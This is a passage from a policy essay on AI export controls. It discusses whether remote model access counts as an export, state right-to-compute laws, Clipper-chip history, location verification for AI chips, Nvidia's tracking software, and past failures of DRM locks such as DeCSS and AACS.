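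The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls that "a considerable stretch". A user types a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside its control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, a change that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

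Commerce can reply that enough access lets a rival copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do. It can also argue, as Rozenshtein explains, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop certain items, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, regardless of who wrote them.

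Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both doubt that using a model remotely is an export in itself, although Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible". They differ mainly over the models' answers. Rozenshtein thinks the danger of certain answers might justify a general ban if Anthropic's filters didn't work, while the essay objects that the letter named the models and mentioned no particular kind of answer. Reddie considers the whole matter unsettled. The narrower reading seems better for the order as Commerce wrote it, although an order limited to answers that help with cyberattacks would have been easier to defend. The November 2026 rule on rented computing avoids the problem, because exporters need the licence for shipping chips to a data centre, which is an export by any definition.

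One customer did sue. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawsuits and has employees in Canada, filed its case in Washington on 23 June. Legion said it had built its product on Fable 5 under a contract that gave it the right to use the model. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), was that the order went beyond the powers Congress had granted. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers. That exemption wouldn't help much against an order based on the 2018 Act, which doesn't contain it.

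Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge has ruled on any of this. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Her complaint is more about fair procedure than speech.

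A speech claim about access would also have to identify whose speech the government had restricted. Fletcher was protecting Bernstein's right to speak, and said she was not concerned with the rights of foreign listeners. Anthropic could argue that its model's answers are its own speech, but this may be hard to argue when the company says it can't fully predict them. American users could claim a right to receive information, but the government would reply that it never told Anthropic to cut them off.

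### Chips

Speech claims are weakest for chips. A chip expresses nothing, and export licensing depends on the chip's speed and destination, not on what the buyer wants to say with it. Even the majority in *Bernstein* accepted that ordinary laws, such as building-permit requirements, don't count as censorship merely because an official might misuse them against a newspaper. Courts also defer heavily to officials' decisions about goods. In *Karn*, Judge Richey relied on an earlier case in which judges had refused to review whether certain laser mirrors were on the control list.

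A rule about equipment can violate the First Amendment if it singles out people who use the equipment to speak. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. A limit on how much computing power Americans could use to train models that write text would therefore be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a limit on what Nvidia can ship to China. Current American controls mostly restrict exports.

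### A right to compute

Some state legislators have tried to protect computing without having to show that it is speech. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is based on the state constitution's property rights as well as on free expression. It covers hardware, software, algorithms and nearly anything else that processes information, whether people use it to forecast the weather or to write an essay.

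Under the Act, if the state restricts people's ability to own or use computing for lawful purposes, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is much stricter than the O'Brien test. The interest must be of the highest order, and the state must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act names four interests that qualify, and allows for others:

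- making operators of critical infrastructure run by AI adopt a plan for managing the risks;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes;
- preventing nuisances caused by data centres.

An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but legislators replaced that requirement with the risk plan. The protection covers only "lawful purposes", so if Montana made it a crime to train a certain kind of model, the state could argue that the training was no longer lawful and that the test didn't apply. The right is also an ordinary statute, placed among laws on state actions that affect private property (Montana Code Annotated, *Right to compute*, 2025), so a later legislature could repeal it by a simple vote.

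New Hampshire legislators proposed amending the state constitution to say that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". The New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025) records that a House committee voted 17–0 against the amendment in November 2025 and that the House rejected it on 7 January 2026.

Neither measure could have affected the chip controls. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law and gives Congress power over foreign trade. Montana's Act applies only to state and local government and, by its own terms, does not override federal law. A company in Montana therefore needs the same licence to ship an AI chip to China as a company in California. The Act would matter if Montana itself tried to license training runs or cap the size of data centres, but that is less likely than another federal order.

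### What protected the plaintiffs

No order ever stopped the government from enforcing the encryption rules, because Patel suspended her 1997 injunction while the government appealed. But the lawsuits changed what officials did. In June 1995, four months after Bernstein sued, the State Department conceded that its rules didn't cover his paper. The Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn its opinion when the Commerce Department, by then in charge of the rules, relaxed them in January 2000. The administration did so to avoid a ruling and to respond to the commercial and political pressure that had built up against the controls.

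Rulings mattered because they made that risk believable. If the government had expected to win the rehearing, it would have had less reason to change the rules first. In a 1978 decision that also had a lasting effect, the Ninth Circuit read an export rule on "technical data" narrowly to keep it within the First Amendment, and by 1984 the State Department had adopted that reading. On the whole, though, the cost and embarrassment of litigation helped the encryption plaintiffs more than any judgment in their favour did.

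Litigation probably mattered even less in June 2026. Legion's case was a week old when Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic had been negotiating from the start. Rozenshtein had already observed that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry, so the government had its own reason to settle.

This sort of protection favours people with well-known allies or an important industry behind them, and it sets no precedent for anyone else. Commerce could send an identical letter to another company, and that company would have to begin the argument again. Courts are also slow. Bernstein waited more than four years for his appeal ruling, whereas the order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. By the time an appeals court decided a similar case, the model would probably be obsolete.

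### The ruling that would settle the question

No court has decided whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is an export under the 2018 Act. That question is about what the statute means, so Congress could override a court's answer by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

The decisive case on published weights would be one in which Commerce had refused a licence to an American developer who wanted to post a model online. The court would have to decide whether weights are expressive, and then whether to treat the licence as a prior restraint, as in *Bernstein*, or apply the more lenient test in *Corley*. Under *Bernstein*, any licensing scheme for open models would need clear standards, short deadlines and quick review by a judge, whereas under *Corley* the government would mainly have to prove that the model was dangerous. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question nationwide.

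The government can prevent either ruling by withdrawing its order before the court decides, as it did in 2000 and 2026. Judges may still decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and would always end too soon for a court to rule, but someone has to continue the case after getting back what they lost.

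## Whether buyers accept government features in chips

Courts give chip buyers little protection against government controls, but buyers can refuse to buy products that contain them. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and let the authorities decrypt them, and almost nobody outside the government bought it. Congress is now considering a law that would make exporters of AI chips check where the chips are after sale. Nvidia has cited Clipper as a warning against building government controls into chips, while supporters of the law say that a location check is a different kind of feature. Refusing is also harder for a cloud company that wants the best AI chips, because it has few other suppliers, whereas Clipper's potential customers could easily do without it.

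### How Clipper worked

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. AT&T had been planning to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES, the 56-bit standard, and officials worried that police would no longer be able to tap a suspect's line. They persuaded AT&T to use the NSA-designed Clipper instead. Its encryption method, Skipjack, was classified. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, which allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES, so Clipper offered buyers better protection than DES against everyone except the government.

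Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key of its own, called the unit key. The government split every unit key into two halves and gave them to two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office of the Treasury. To make the halves, it combined the key with a random string of the same length:

unit key = half A ⊕ half B

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either half alone gives no information about the key, so a corrupt official at one agency could not recover it without a partner at the other. Critics replied that both agencies answered to the President.

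A call worked like this:

1. The two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key, which encrypted that call only.
2. The caller's chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key. It added its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the session key.
3. The chip encrypted all 128 bits with a "family key" that every Clipper chip shared, and sent the result with the call. Officials called this the Law Enforcement Access Field.
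4. The receiving chip recalculated the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it didn't match.
5. Police with a court order could record the call, use the family key to read the serial number, and ask the two agencies for their halves of the unit key. With the unit key they could recover the session key and listen.

In 1994 *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, by Matt Blaze of AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that step 4 didn't stop people from using Skipjack while withholding the access field, as it was meant to. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing the test. A user could feed random strings to their own chip until it accepted one, then send that string in place of the real field. The receiving chip would decrypt the call as usual, but police would recover a meaningless serial number and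 no session key.

Blaze tested this on a computer card with the same access system. Each attempt took about 38 thousandths of a second, so the search took about 42 minutes on average:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds

Few people would wait that long to start a telephone call, but someone sending an encrypted file might. Two cooperating users didn't need to search at all, because the sender could leave the field out and the recipient's equipment could generate a valid one. The NSA answered that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose an easier method. That was probably true, but it was an awkward defence because the chip was meant to keep wiretaps working.

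### Why so few people bought it

The public disliked the scheme well before Blaze found the flaw. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, collected close to 50,000 signatures against it by email. When the government asked for comments on making Clipper a federal standard, it received about 300, and two were favourable. In a Time/CNN poll of March 1994, 80 per cent of people who had heard a description of the chip opposed it.

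The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, which it had the authority to do because the standard was voluntary. Officials hoped that government orders would make Clipper cheap and common enough for everyone else to buy it too. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's telephone devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Total sales were between 10,000 and 20,000, mostly to the government.

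The strategy made some sense, because people mostly use whatever encryption comes with a product, as the history of web browsers showed. Criminals also talk on ordinary telephones that they know police can tap. If every telephone had contained a Clipper chip, most criminals might have used it without thinking. But Clipper came in an expensive extra box, so only people who cared about secrecy had a reason to buy it, and they were also the people who most objected to the government holding a key.

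Buyers also had alternatives. AT&T sold versions of the same device without Clipper, PGP was free, and anyone could make an unencrypted call. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a chip whose keys the US government held, although the government promised to make it easy to export.

In July 1994 Vice President Gore told a member of Congress that the administration would consider alternatives to Clipper for computers. By 1996 Clipper had failed as a product and officials had switched to "key recovery", which they tied to export licences. The federal standard remained in effect until 2015.

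### Checking where a chip is

A location check serves a different purpose, which is to help American officials learn where a chip is after export. They know where the exporter sent it but usually not where it went afterwards. A company in Malaysia can receive a legal shipment and resell it to a buyer in China, and an inspector may not visit for months.

Satellite positioning can't reliably verify where a chip is. The signals are often too weak to reach chips inside a data centre, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that equipment for faking them costs as little as $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead favours locating a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message.

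1. A "landmark", a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which proves which chip answered, and stops the clock.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

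Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger figure is safer for officials to use, because a smuggler might send part of the message by radio.

A reply in 10 milliseconds from a landmark in Singapore would therefore prove that the chip was not in mainland China, which is much farther away. Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". They can't tell its exact location from one reply.

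The method works less well near a border. If a landmark stands 150 km from China, a chip's reply must arrive within one millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. Ordinary network equipment can easily add more delay than that, so an honest owner could fail the test. A government would need landmarks close to the data centres it wanted to check, and fast connections between the two.

IAPS estimates that location checks are accurate to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the proposed law, gives a figure of about 50 miles in *The Chip Security Act*. A chip's reply must arrive in about half a millisecond to prove that the chip is within 50 miles of a landmark, so this accuracy is realistic only where a landmark is nearby. Combining several landmarks can give a closer estimate, but an owner can distort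 it by delaying some replies more than others.

However, an owner can only make a chip look farther away. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports critics' fear that smugglers could deceive the check with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. Those tricks work against systems that trust an internet address, but they all slow the reply, so they can't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. IAPS raises the harder case of a well-funded adversary using private fibre to answer faster than the verifier expects. This works against a system that assumes normal network speeds, but not against a limit based on the speed of light. An adversary could also try to extract a chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the landmark.

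### What the check would cost and miss

The fullest recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It compares methods by whether officials can verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and how often they can repeat it. The paper favors a central system of timed pings, with inspectors visiting suspicious sites. It found pings cheaper than inspections and easier to scale as the number of chips grows.

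CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often it is resold. If each owner had to report only its own chips, a chip that changed hands three times could disappear without any owner admitting to the loss. The responsible body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designer or an outside organisation. CSET would have an outside organisation, certified by the bureau, run the servers, because a chip designer has a commercial interest in not finding smuggled chips. Each company would choose its own method at first, and the bureau could require a particular one after a trial period.

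CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a similar estimate for the chips' software update alone, and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $25,000 per server. At $30,000 a chip, even the highest annual figure for the servers equals the price of only about 400 chips, so their cost is unlikely to be the main objection.

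CSIS also warns that a new design takes two or three years and that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. These figures matter if the law requires new hardware, but they have little bearing on a software update. Exporters could still spend more on staff time, audits and legal advice than on the servers.

CSET expects the checks to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks that serious shortcomings limit their value and have received too little attention. CSIS notes that some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons, and that large cloud companies don't switch on all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond may be in China or in a warehouse. It adds that a Chinese military contractor may be renting a chip that is exactly where it should be.

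The last problem limits the whole approach. A location check helps with smuggling if officials have enough staff to follow up the leads, but it can't help with customers who rent chips abroad, which is what the November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to address.

### Whether Clipper is a fair comparison

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia argued that a control hard-wired into a chip gives hackers a single point to attack, and that the security world had learned this "the hard way" from Clipper. The company rejected a comparison with phones that can be located or erased when lost, because those features are optional and the user controls them. It did not object to monitoring software that customers know about and agree to.

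The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it doesn't want backdoors either. It argues that a location check isn't a second Clipper because the check needs only new software, it can't reveal what the chip is computing, and companies would run it openly, whereas Clipper relied on a secret encryption method. Companies would receive the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

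The second reason is by far the strongest. A thief who stole both halves of Clipper's key database could have listened to any conversation on those telephones, whereas breaking into a location server would mainly reveal where the data centres were. An army might consider that a serious leak, but most companies advertise where their data centres are.

The other two reasons are weaker. A software update is cheaper than new hardware, but it can also reach chips people already own, so it leaves them less choice than Clipper did. On openness, the Action Fund defines a backdoor as hidden and undocumented access. Clipper would hardly count as one by that definition, because the government announced its access at the start. Buyers knew about the access and still rejected it, so telling them about a feature won't necessarily make them accept it.

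Nvidia's use of the Clipper case is also flawed. Nvidia writes that researchers found faults in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. Blaze's best-known attack, however, let users shut out the police without weakening their encryption. The attack is good evidence that users can defeat a built-in control, but not that outsiders will break in through one. The export-grade keys behind the FREAK and Logjam attacks would have been a better example for Nvidia because they put ordinary users at risk.

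Supporters and critics also disagree about what the bill would lead to. The Action Fund quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism", which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But CSIS reports that under the May 2025 version, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have to study further features, including ways to slow a chip down, and the government could require these features within two years. IAPS, which supports location checks, suggests that regulators might one day disable chips that can't prove where they are, and compares this to printer cartridges that work only in one region.

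A ping can't turn off a chip, but officials could use it to identify which chips to turn off if a later law gave them the means. The present bill bans kill switches, but that ban will last only as long as Congress supports it. Under the power reading, this is the main worry about any such system.

### Trust abroad

China's reaction showed how easily a dispute can start. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a slower chip Nvidia made for China. The regulator said American experts had claimed that the chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. Washington had decided to let H20 sales resume only a few weeks before the summons.

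The episode is only partial evidence that security features can cause commercial damage, though CSIS treats it as an early example. China was already helping Huawei and other domestic chip makers replace Nvidia, so its regulator had reasons to raise doubts about the H20 whether or not it believed the allegation. The episode does show that a foreign government can use a tracking law against an American company when the law has only been proposed. Nvidia then had to prove that its chip lacked a feature, which is much harder than describing a feature it has.

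CSIS is more worried about friendly countries. It points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they fear American control through its software. It expects chip makers in Europe and Israel to advertise their products as neutral. The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because Europe makes other fighters, though not exact equivalents, while no European or Israeli company sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's best in a large AI data centre.

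CSIS also says that Clipper led European and Asian firms to market alternatives as more private, and that American companies lost business as a result. Foreign firms won customers that way in the 1990s, but the clearest example, Brokat, was competing with browsers that had weak export-grade encryption. Clipper's own effect on exports is hard to find because few devices with the chip were sold.

The best argument about trust is that sales could fall years after the features are introduced. Customers kept using GPS during the long period when Europe was building Galileo as a substitute. A government that dislikes American location checks may likewise keep buying Nvidia chips for ten years while it pays for an alternative, so its reaction wouldn't show up in the first few years of sales figures.

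### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the government 180 days to require location verification for advanced AI chips before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reproduces the main clauses, which would require exported chips to have a security mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, as far as is practicable with existing techniques.

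Instead of a ping, the mechanism could be periodic audits at the customer's site or a certificate from an American-headquartered company that it controls the chips. The Commerce Department would decide which methods to accept. The Action Fund points out that these alternatives give data centres without an internet connection a way to comply. Rehman objects that a customer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors visit at short notice to prevent the same problem.

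The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the November interview with MIT Technology Review in which he said this. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked it to confirm the account.

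The two positions are more compatible than they look. Nvidia can probably write software that answers a timed ping, and the Action Fund reports working prototypes on the H100. Nobody has yet run such a system worldwide against owners who are trying to cheat, so the association could fairly call that untested. But trade groups have also argued that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, and the Action Fund is right that only a global deployment could meet that condition.

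In November 2026 the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators were due to settle the final text that month.

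### Nvidia's own tracking requirement

While Congress debated, Nvidia built tracking software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It announced the software in December 2025, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that Nvidia said it had no kill switch. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

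Customers had practical reasons to want the tool, Fleet Intelligence. It is free, shows them which machines are overheating or failing, and checks cryptographically that nobody has interfered with a chip's software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from operating data and communication delays. By November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is a small share of the chips Nvidia has sold, but several times the number of Clipper telephones AT&T ever sold.

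On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool lets a neocloud verify the identity and location of its chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits it. The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to Congress about smuggling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's description of the requirement as a change from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

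The requirement is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in Nvidia's 2025 post. Fleet Intelligence is still software, and customers know they are running it. But the post defended such tools partly because users controlled them and consented to them, and a neocloud that must install the tool to get chips has consented much less freely. Nvidia has kept its promise not to build a kill switch, but the requirement weakens part of its argument for that promise.

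Nvidia's arrangement also falls short of CSET's design, because Nvidia supplies the system that checks on its own chips and the requirement covers only one type of customer. A smuggler who buys through a server dealer, or through a company that says the chips are for its own use, may never have to install the tool.

### When there is no equal chip to buy instead

Early signs are that cloud companies will comply. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and put honest customers through another layer of checks. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

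Nvidia has already imposed a more costly condition on buyers. It reportedly told foreign data-centre customers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes them rushing to comply, though one said it would "definitely hurt business". If companies will turn away paying customers to keep their supply of Nvidia chips, they are unlikely to give up that supply over a free monitoring program.

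The companies comply with the check without much accepting it, and that affects what they do next. A cloud company that considers the check fair may investigate when twenty chips stop responding, while one that resents it may do the minimum and report a network fault. The resentful company will also have more reason to try a rival's chip as soon as one is good enough, even if it is somewhat slower.

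Buyers also differ in their ability to refuse such features. A small neocloud has almost no bargaining power. Google designs its own AI chips, and other large American cloud companies have begun to do the same, so they could resist a feature they disliked, although the proposed law mainly concerns exports. A foreign government can pay more for a worse chip if it values independence enough. China is the clearest case, since Huawei offers it a substitute and its regulators can discourage companies from buying American chips. Location checks could therefore work best on customers in Malaysia or Brazil, who have little choice, and still give China more reason to build its own chips.

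Washington could give buyers a reason to want the feature. IAPS thinks reliable checks could reduce the need for bans on whole countries, and CSIS, despite its doubts, would let companies that volunteer for verification get chips under simpler rules. A company like Rudometkin's might value a quicker licence more than any privacy it lost. The government promised easier exports with Clipper too, and foreign buyers still stayed away. But Clipper would have let Washington hold the keys to their conversations, and they could buy encryption elsewhere. A Malaysian data centre would give up only its approximate location, which its landlord, its electricity company and Nvidia already know.

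## Whether locks hold against a device's owner

A cloud company can install Nvidia's tracking software to get its chips, then try to defeat the software once the chips are in its own building, where it can spend as much time and money on them as it likes. Film studios, console makers and Nvidia have all sold products with locks meant to bind their owners, and owners broke most of those locks within four years. The locks failed worst where one person worked out how to break them and everyone else copied the method. Engineers who want AI chips to run only with a licence hope to make each chip require a separate break, but the attackers could be working for a government.

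### How one key opened every DVD

A DVD player has to decrypt a film to show it, so every player contains the secrets needed to unlock a disc. The film studios adopted an encryption method called the Content Scramble System, or CSS, in 1996, and DVDs went on sale in the United States early the next year. CSS used three layers of keys:

- A title key encrypted the film.
- A disc key encrypted the title key.
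- Player keys encrypted the disc key. Each disc carried about 400 copies of its disc key, most of them encrypted with different player keys.

Manufacturers promised to keep their player keys secret in return for a licence. All players of one model had the same keys, and anyone who learned a single key could decrypt almost every film on sale. The studios could make future discs that didn't work with that key, but then honest customers with that model couldn't play new films, and the key would still open discs already in the shops.

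In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online worked out the DVD encryption method and its keys by studying a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs on an ordinary Windows computer, and Johansen posted it on the internet. Within months hundreds of websites offered it. Johansen said he wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system. A Norwegian court acquitted him in 2003.

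The encryption was also weak. Its keys were 40 bits long, the length that American export rules then favoured. In *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, Stevenson (1999) showed that faults in the method let an attacker decrypt films without the manufacturers' keys, so storing those keys securely would not have protected the films. A home computer could recover a disc key in under 18 seconds. In *DVD Encryption Broken*, Schneier (1999) wrote that the break should have surprised nobody, least of all the entertainment industry.

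### Keys that the studios could revoke

For the next generation of discs, HD-DVD and Blu-ray, film and electronics companies developed the Advanced Access Content System, or AACS. It used 128-bit keys and gave each player its own set. If someone extracted a player's keys, the body that ran AACS could design new discs that locked out those keys but still worked in every other player.

ISE (2005), a security consultancy, pointed out the main weakness before the discs went on sale. The studios could revoke a player's keys only if they knew which player had leaked them, and an attacker could hide that. ISE preferred a rival system, but its warning was sound. *AACS* (2007), from a series by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), added that revocation protects only discs made afterwards. It also explained that an attacker could keep a player's keys private and publish only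 the keys to particular films, which gave the studios less to trace.

The first HD-DVD players reached American shops in April 2006, and by the end of December someone had begun decrypting the films. In February 2007 an attacker published a processing key, a number that could decrypt the whole first generation of HD-DVDs when combined with other information on the disc, according to Financial Cryptography (2007). The body that ran AACS, the discs' encryption system, sent legal notices telling websites to remove the number. On 1 May users of Digg, a popular news site, reposted it faster than the staff could delete it, and the site's founder gave up that evening. People printed the number on T-shirts and set it to music. Most of them had no use for the key but objected to a company forbidding them to write down a number.

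The studios changed the AACS keys for their discs in May 2007, and Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* appeared on 18 May. A later post on the centre's Freedom to Tinker blog described the industry as changing keys every ninety days while attackers promptly found the new ones. After four generations of discs, popular programs could still decrypt them all. By then companies were selling circumvention software, so their customers were paying for the work of breaking each new set of keys. Revocation protected each new batch of discs for a while, but once attackers had the keys to a batch, it stayed open.

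### The ban on circumvention tools

The law also protected the studios' locks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal in the United States to break a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply a tool for doing so. The ban covers a tool if its main purpose is to break such locks, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. Someone who breaks the law deliberately for profit can face five years in prison for a first offence.

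The Act was more effective against businesses than against free programs. The studios won an order against DeCSS, and an appeals court upheld it in *Universal v. Corley*, but people elsewhere went on sharing the program. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, had to withdraw its product after a court ruled against it in 2004, and it closed that year. Parliament had similar success against Radio Caroline's suppliers and advertisers, who, like 321 Studios, could be identified and located and had money to lose.

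The ban can cover owners who have good reasons to open a lock. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, and since 2010 these have let people unlock their own phones to install software that the maker hasn't approved. But the exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock, not the sale of tools for doing it, so an owner who is allowed to open a device may have nowhere to buy the tools lawfully.

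### The darknet argument

The best-known argument that such locks must fail came from four Microsoft engineers. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from floppy disks to the internet. LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* reported on the paper when they presented it at a workshop in 2002. They started from three assumptions:

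1. Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

Only one person needs to break the lock, because everyone else can download the result. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if breaking one player made it possible to break all the others, and their main example was CSS, the encryption used on DVDs. A stronger system would confine each break to one machine, but even then nobody could recall a film once an unlocked copy was circulating. They thought stronger locks might even reduce a company's sales, since an unlocked copy is more useful to the customer than a locked one.

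Their evidence also shows that a product can succeed commercially even after its lock is broken. They observed that DVDs had succeeded "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", although DeCSS had been available for three years. They wrote that existing locks typically held for months to years, though mostly on material that few people wanted.

The argument applies only partly to AI chips. Biddle and colleagues excluded military and industrial secrets from it because armies and companies don't distribute them to millions of strangers. They also thought it was easier to tie a program to one machine than to protect a film, because the designer only has to prevent tampering, not hide a secret as well, though they acknowledged that people had broken every such scheme up to then. Most importantly, nobody can download an unlocked chip. An attacker can share only the method, and its value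 to others depends on how much of the work they must repeat on their own chips.

### Trusted computing

Members of the same Microsoft group were working on stronger locks for personal computers. In June 2002 the company revealed Palladium, a plan to run protected programs in a part of the computer that the owner's other software couldn't read. Palladium would rely on a security chip like one the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, or TCPA, had already specified. Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard had founded the alliance in 1999.

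The chip keeps a record of the software that a computer loads. It uses a hash, a short number calculated from a file, which changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one character. As the computer starts, each program calculates the hash of the next one before running it, and the chip updates its record:

new record = hash(old record + hash of the next program)

Software can add to the record but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final number depends on every program in the sequence. Remote attestation uses that number to convince somebody far away:

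1. A distant party, such as a film company, sends the computer a random number.
2. The chip signs the random number and its record with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. The company checks the signature, which proves that a genuine chip produced the report, and compares the record with those of software it accepts.
4. It sends the film only if they match.

The random number prevents the owner from changing the software and then sending a report made before the change. The chip can also encrypt a file so that it opens only when the record has a particular value.

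The security engineer Ross Anderson published a widely read critique of the plans in 2002. He argued that they would transfer control of a computer from its owner to whoever wrote the software. A company could make documents that no rival's program could open, and a court or government could order a document deleted from every machine that held it. Supporters replied that owners could switch the feature off. Anderson thought this would help little if the programs and documents people needed worked only with it on.

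### The owner override

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a compromise called "owner override". He accepted that a security chip could protect people from viruses and thieves, but objected that remote attestation treated the owner as an enemy. The override would let someone physically present at the computer make the chip report whatever software record the owner chose. A virus couldn't trigger the override, so the owner could still detect unwanted changes. An employer could still check its staff's laptops, because the employer owns them.

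But a film company could no longer use the report to control its customers. Supporters of attestation objected that people sometimes have good reasons to verify a machine they don't own, such as to check that other players in an online game aren't cheating. The industry didn't adopt the override. An override would make an export lock useless, because the owner is the person the government wants to restrict.

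### How security chips became normal

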